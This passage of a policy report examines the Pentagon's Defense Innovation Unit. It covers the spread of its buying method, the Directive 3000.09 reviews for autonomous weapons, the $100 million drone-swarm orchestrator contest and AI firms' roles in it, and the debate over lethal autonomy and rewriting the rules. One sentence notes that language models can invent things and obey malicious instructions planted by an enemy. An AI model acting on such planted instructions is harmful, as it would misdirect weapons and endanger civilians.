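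The best-documented causes of delay in DIU's projects have been missing long-term funding and, for small drones, a shortage of parts. Neither is related to ethics reviews, and a few hours of worksheets cannot explain a wait of several years. The Barrier Removal Board might well help with another problem West described, the wait for permission to run software on military networks. Less testing could easily slow projects down, since failures like the drone-boat collision also cause delays.

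It is unclear whether DIU still publishes the guidelines or requires companies to follow them. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy, which could have led DIU to revise or withdraw the guidelines. West did not mention them when he described DIU's methods to Congress in May 2026, but this is only weak evidence that DIU has stopped using them, since a short statement about combat power might leave out worksheets that staff use regularly.

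### What DIU caused and what others decided

The Pentagon-wide Responsible AI Toolkit built on DIU's guidelines and on standards from other organizations, according to the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. Goodman said that DIU had given its paper to several civilian agencies, including the Department of Transportation. This is good evidence that other officials found the work useful, though not that they followed it.

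DIU's way of buying has spread much further, and a November 2025 strategy made it the Pentagon's default for software. West told Congress that President Trump had ordered a preference for commercial products and other transaction agreements in April 2025.

Congress had authorized the agreements long before DIU existed. DIU built a repeatable competition around them and used it hundreds of times, which gave Hegseth a working method to copy. DIU has also helped train other Pentagon buyers in the method, and the Pentagon is expanding that training. But DIU could not order the Army or the Navy to use it. The method was optional for the services for nine years and became the default only when their superiors ordered it. The most likely explanation is that DIU's work made the change practical, but it took decisions by the White House and Hegseth to bring it about.

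The AI strategy shows less sign of DIU's influence. Hegseth did not name DIU in the memo and gave most of the work to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He required every defense agency and field activity to choose at least three projects that would follow the strategy's lead projects. This requirement also applied to DIU, which he made a field activity in another memo the same day.

Autonomous Warfare Command is a harder case because a DIU director is leading the effort to create it. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced the plan on September 30 at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Project Agincourt, which West runs, has a year to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. In a November memo that Vincent obtained, West and his deputy promised to nominate a commander by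 January 7, 2027, and to have the command ready for initial operations by October 1.

Hegseth wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service, and Congress must authorize a new combatant command of this kind. West and his deputy planned to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress passes no legislation. Congress may therefore have less control over the result than the legal requirement suggests.

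The memo gives part of the command's mission as "winning the cost exchange", which is very close to how West described DIU's task in May. These ideas may be West's, or Hegseth's, more than DIU's. West had come from outside and led DIU for only seven months, and Hegseth had told him to bring down the cost per kill.

Hegseth had also begun to centralize drone programs before he announced the command. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, wrote in July that Hegseth had ordered a separate manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the Pentagon's top leadership. If the new command gets its own buying powers, it could take over much of the drone work that is now DIU's first priority, as DAWG took over Replicator.

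## Case reports: DIU and lethal autonomy

Directive 3000.09 determines what approval the Pentagon needs before it can use drones that choose their own targets, whether DIU or the new command ends up buying them. Ash Carter signed the first version in 2012, less than three years before he founded DIU. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days. There was no public sign of a new version by early December 2026. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules, but officials may have replaced it without publishing the new version.

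### Two reviews and a waiver

The 2023 text requires three senior Department of Defense officials to approve most autonomous weapons at two stages. Before formal development, approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its software, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. A remotely piloted drone also needs review if new software would make it autonomous.

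The first review deals mainly with design and plans. The officials check that people can exercise enough judgment over the use of force, and that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and they require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. The second review deals with results. The officials look for realistic tests that account for enemy interference, adequate operator training, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

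Four groups of weapons are exempt from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again only against equipment; and
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.

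If there is an urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the reviews. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

The rules fit DIU's projects imperfectly. In the Pentagon's traditional process, formal development of a smaller program begins after a particular design review. A DIU project that starts with a commercial product may never have such a review, so it could be hard to say when the first approval is due. The timing of the second approval is clearer. DIU can test an autonomous weapon without that approval but needs it before fielding the weapon. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and the definition expressly covers prototypes.

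There was also a possible conflict of interest. From August 2025 until March 2026, Emil Michael was both DIU's acting director and the under secretary for research and engineering, so he might have had to review a weapon that his own office was developing. Two other officials would still have had to agree.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise in advance by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets and what type of target it may hit. It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does.

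### Replicator and the policy office

In 2024, while DIU was choosing weapons for Replicator, Aditi Kumar, then a deputy director of DIU, told a conference that Pentagon policy requires human judgment in the deployment of weapons, not a human in the loop, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’*. She said her team was working closely with the Pentagon's policy office on how the policy applied.

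DIU was doing several jobs at once. It selected drones while commanders in the Pacific worked out how to use them, and the commanders might plan for more autonomy than the drones had. If DIU then built that autonomy and the directive applied, DIU would also bring in the policy office and try to speed up the review.

Early consultation makes sense because whether a drone needs approval can depend on how commanders intend to use it. But the arrangement could put pressure on reviewers, who might receive a weapon after DIU had signed contracts and promised a delivery date. Kumar said Replicator had eased her colleagues' fear of getting into trouble, and that they would get some things wrong. Accepting mistakes is healthy when a drone might fail to take off, but less reassuring when it might attack the wrong people.

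Outsiders cannot tell how the consultation went. Officials had not disclosed which weapons were under review, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming. The reviewers may have rejected a Replicator weapon, approved all of them or never received one. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit details of how a weapon recognizes targets, but publishing the number of reviews, rejections and waivers would reveal much less.

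### The $100 million challenge

DIU's most direct known work on the control of armed drone swarms began on January 13, 2026, when it, DAWG and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that lets one person direct many unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles from different makers. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explained that commanders need this software because they don't have enough troops to assign one to each drone, as Ukrainian units do.

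In *Team Players*, Strachan quotes one of DIU's examples, an order to shadow a vessel from 20 kilometers away while avoiding its radar. The software first turns the commander's speech into text, then has to separate the task (follow that ship) from its limits (the distance and the radar). According to AI Spectrum India's *The US Defence announces $100M prize for AI orchastrator*, DIU wanted software that puts the order into a common command format, picks suitable actions from a "playbook" for each type of vehicle and keeps logs for later review. The software might send one aircraft to watch the ship and use a boat to relay the signal. If the ship turns, the software changes the routes without waiting for a new order.

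Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reported that DIU's guidance required the orchestrator software to work with an intermittent connection and perhaps eventually with none. The software also had to show operators accurately what they could still control, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

DIU gave companies 12 days to apply to the contest, and those it selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being notified. Manson reported for Bloomberg, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, that the contest had five phases over six months. The first phase involved only software. Later phases moved to real vehicles and called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which seems to mean a whole mission, including any attack.

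Companies had to complete each stage to advance to the next. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Michael promised immediate follow-on contracts to those that performed well. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. This requirement is important, but a person can understand what drones are doing without having chosen their targets.

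### The companies and their limits

Elon Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were among the companies selected, and people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that the two companies would work on the whole project. Musk had signed an open letter in 2015 warning about autonomous weapons. OpenAI had a narrower role, supporting a successful bid from the technology company Applied Intuition. According to the bid document, OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' instructions into digital ones. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

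OpenAI's limit is meaningful, but the company's technology still plays a part in targeting. If a commander orders drones to hit the launchers near the bridge, the software that translates the order has to determine which launchers and which bridge the commander means. An error could send every drone to the wrong place, even though another company's software carries out the attack. OpenAI also said that two bids used its open-source technology and that it would ensure any use followed its policies. Those policies may be hard to enforce if other companies run the technology themselves.

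Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing, following an internal ethics review, even though its bid had been successful.

Anthropic also submitted a bid, while it was still negotiating with the Pentagon in a dispute about autonomous weapons, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The Pentagon refused and insisted on "any lawful use". On February 27 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.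 Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

Entering the contest did not necessarily contradict Anthropic's position, because the company had asked only to limit military use, and software can translate orders without choosing targets. Anthropic's dispute was with the Pentagon's leadership, and no public evidence suggests that DIU started it or could have settled it.

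On November 19, ten months after the contest's launch, the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the orchestrator program, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It is unclear which companies won, how much they received or how well their software performed. In the announcement, Max Strasiser, Project Agincourt's chief operating officer, said that Major Zack Laser and his team were leading the effort. As with Replicator, other Pentagon offices seem to have taken over much of a project that DIU helped start.

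### Where a person still chooses

Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy landing on an island. If she marks three boats on a screen and orders the drones to sink them, she has chosen the targets, and the software decides only which drone attacks which boat and when. If she orders the drones to sink any landing craft that crosses a certain line, the software chooses the targets. The orchestrator could accept either order, and she could give either one in a single sentence.

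Her choice can also become nominal. If the software finds 40 boats and gives her a minute to approve the attacks, she has a second and a half for each and can do little more than trust the list. She might also approve a summary of "hostile vessels" without noticing that the software has included a fishing boat. And if jamming cuts the link after she approves the attack, she can no longer call it off.

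Some orders are ambiguous from the start. One of DIU's sample commands told vehicles to hold their position unless a threat crossed "Line Bravo". It did not define a threat or specify how the vehicles should respond to one. A careful designer would have the vehicles report the crossing and request instructions, but that might be impossible without a connection.

A separate Pentagon experiment that January shows how hard it is to judge a weapon's autonomy from outside. In "Swarm Forge", one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the drone then found them again. If so, the swarm was probably semi-autonomous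 and would not have needed senior review.

DIU has also asked companies for "aided target recognition" software for remotely operated gun mounts. The software would find and track possible targets so that an operator could engage them faster. It was meant mainly to target drones, but also vehicles and "man-sized targets". The request is direct evidence that DIU wants software to recognize people as possible targets, but not that it wants guns that fire at them without a person's decision.

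### The arguments over lethal autonomy

Critics argue that target recognition is too unreliable, and even a low error rate can be dangerous where civilians greatly outnumber enemies. Suppose a drone correctly identifies 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes only 2 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with 10 military trucks and 490 civilian ones, it would label about 10 of each as military, so about half of its attacks would hit civilians.

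There are no public error rates from DIU's projects to show whether its software is better or worse than this. The 2025 boat collision involved software that controls vehicles, not software that recognizes targets. The nearest thing to evidence about the orchestrator comes from some defense officials, who told Bloomberg they wanted generative AI limited to translating orders because they feared it might otherwise control the drones. Strachan similarly said that language models fill gaps with assumptions, sometimes invent things and can follow malicious instructions planted by an enemy, but he was describing well-known weaknesses of the technology, not the results of DIU's tests.

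Another concern is who would be responsible if a swarm killed the wrong people. The commander may blame the software, the company may blame the order, and the reviewers may say they approved a different use. The 2023 directive makes the people who authorize or operate a weapon responsible for using it with care and within the law. Logs of the kind DIU reportedly asked for would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but would not settle how much a commander should have known about the software's faults.

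Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a fight that nobody wanted. In a standoff at sea, a drone might mistake a patrol boat's maneuver for an attack and fire before any officer can intervene. This argument, too, is about autonomous weapons in general, and no publicly known case involves a DIU weapon.

The evidence from DIU's own work is strongest on the pressure to approve immature systems. Some of the weapons chosen for Replicator were reportedly immature, and the orchestrator contest moved from announcement to testing in weeks. In July 2026, DIU opened another $100 million challenge for unmanned boats that carry at least two attack drones. It aimed to field them within 120 days (Smith, 2026, *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*). If the drones chose their own targets, the senior reviews would have to fit into that schedule. The deadline might put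 pressure on reviewers, but there is no public example of them approving a DIU weapon that was not ready.

Supporters of autonomy reply that remote control fails when the enemy jams the radio. DIU evidently takes this problem seriously, since its requirements for the orchestrator account for lost connections. However, a semi-autonomous drone can also finish its attack after it loses contact. A drone needs to choose targets itself only if it must attack new ones after losing contact.

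Another reply is that rivals are building such weapons anyway. Trump said in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors were deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but he gave no examples. If he is right, the United States needs good defenses, and the directive already exempts many defensive weapons from senior review. A rival's carelessness does not as clearly justify testing offensive weapons less. A growing number of governments and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

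Machines can also keep soldiers out of danger. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, said at the 2024 conference that the military should never send a person to do something dangerous that a machine could do. This is a strong reason to use unmanned vehicles, but not necessarily autonomous ones, since a remotely piloted drone also protects its operator. Paparo thought that more offensive operations demanded more human accountability. He also said commanders can accept more risk with unmanned systems, which may save lives but could make commanders more willing to start a dangerous operation.

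Supporters point out that existing law still applies, and the 2023 directive requires lawyers to check each weapon against the law of war. But that law gives commanders general duties, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and does not set an acceptable error rate for software. Its protection depends on how well officials test and review each weapon, and those reviews are secret.

### Rewriting the rules

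Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave Hegseth until about September 3 to update the directive and told him to review it every year afterward. It did not directly order him to weaken the reviews that the directive requires. Trump called for removing "unnecessary barriers" to the use of AI, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can control. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due about a month after the updated directive, so officials had to rewrite the rules for weapons before they had settled how to test the AI in them.

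The quick schedule worried Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether enemies might trick a weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American troops, and whether DAWG had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26, but it is unclear whether Hegseth gave any.

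There is also disagreement about how much the definitions need to change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing ones instead of replacing them. Even small changes could have large effects. If a new version counted "any tank of this model" as a specific target group, for instance, many weapons that now need senior review would become semi-autonomous and exempt from that review.

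Congress may limit the Pentagon's freedom to make such changes. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons, which would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record how each weapon selects targets and maintain a database of failures and near misses. The committee did not oppose lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

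Putting the reviews into law would prevent Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, since the board can waive only requirements that Congress has not enacted. It would not guarantee good testing, because the draft gives a central role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House committee's version, approved on June 5, is less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to officials. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate committee's rules would pass the full Congress, and it is unclear how much of either version will become law.
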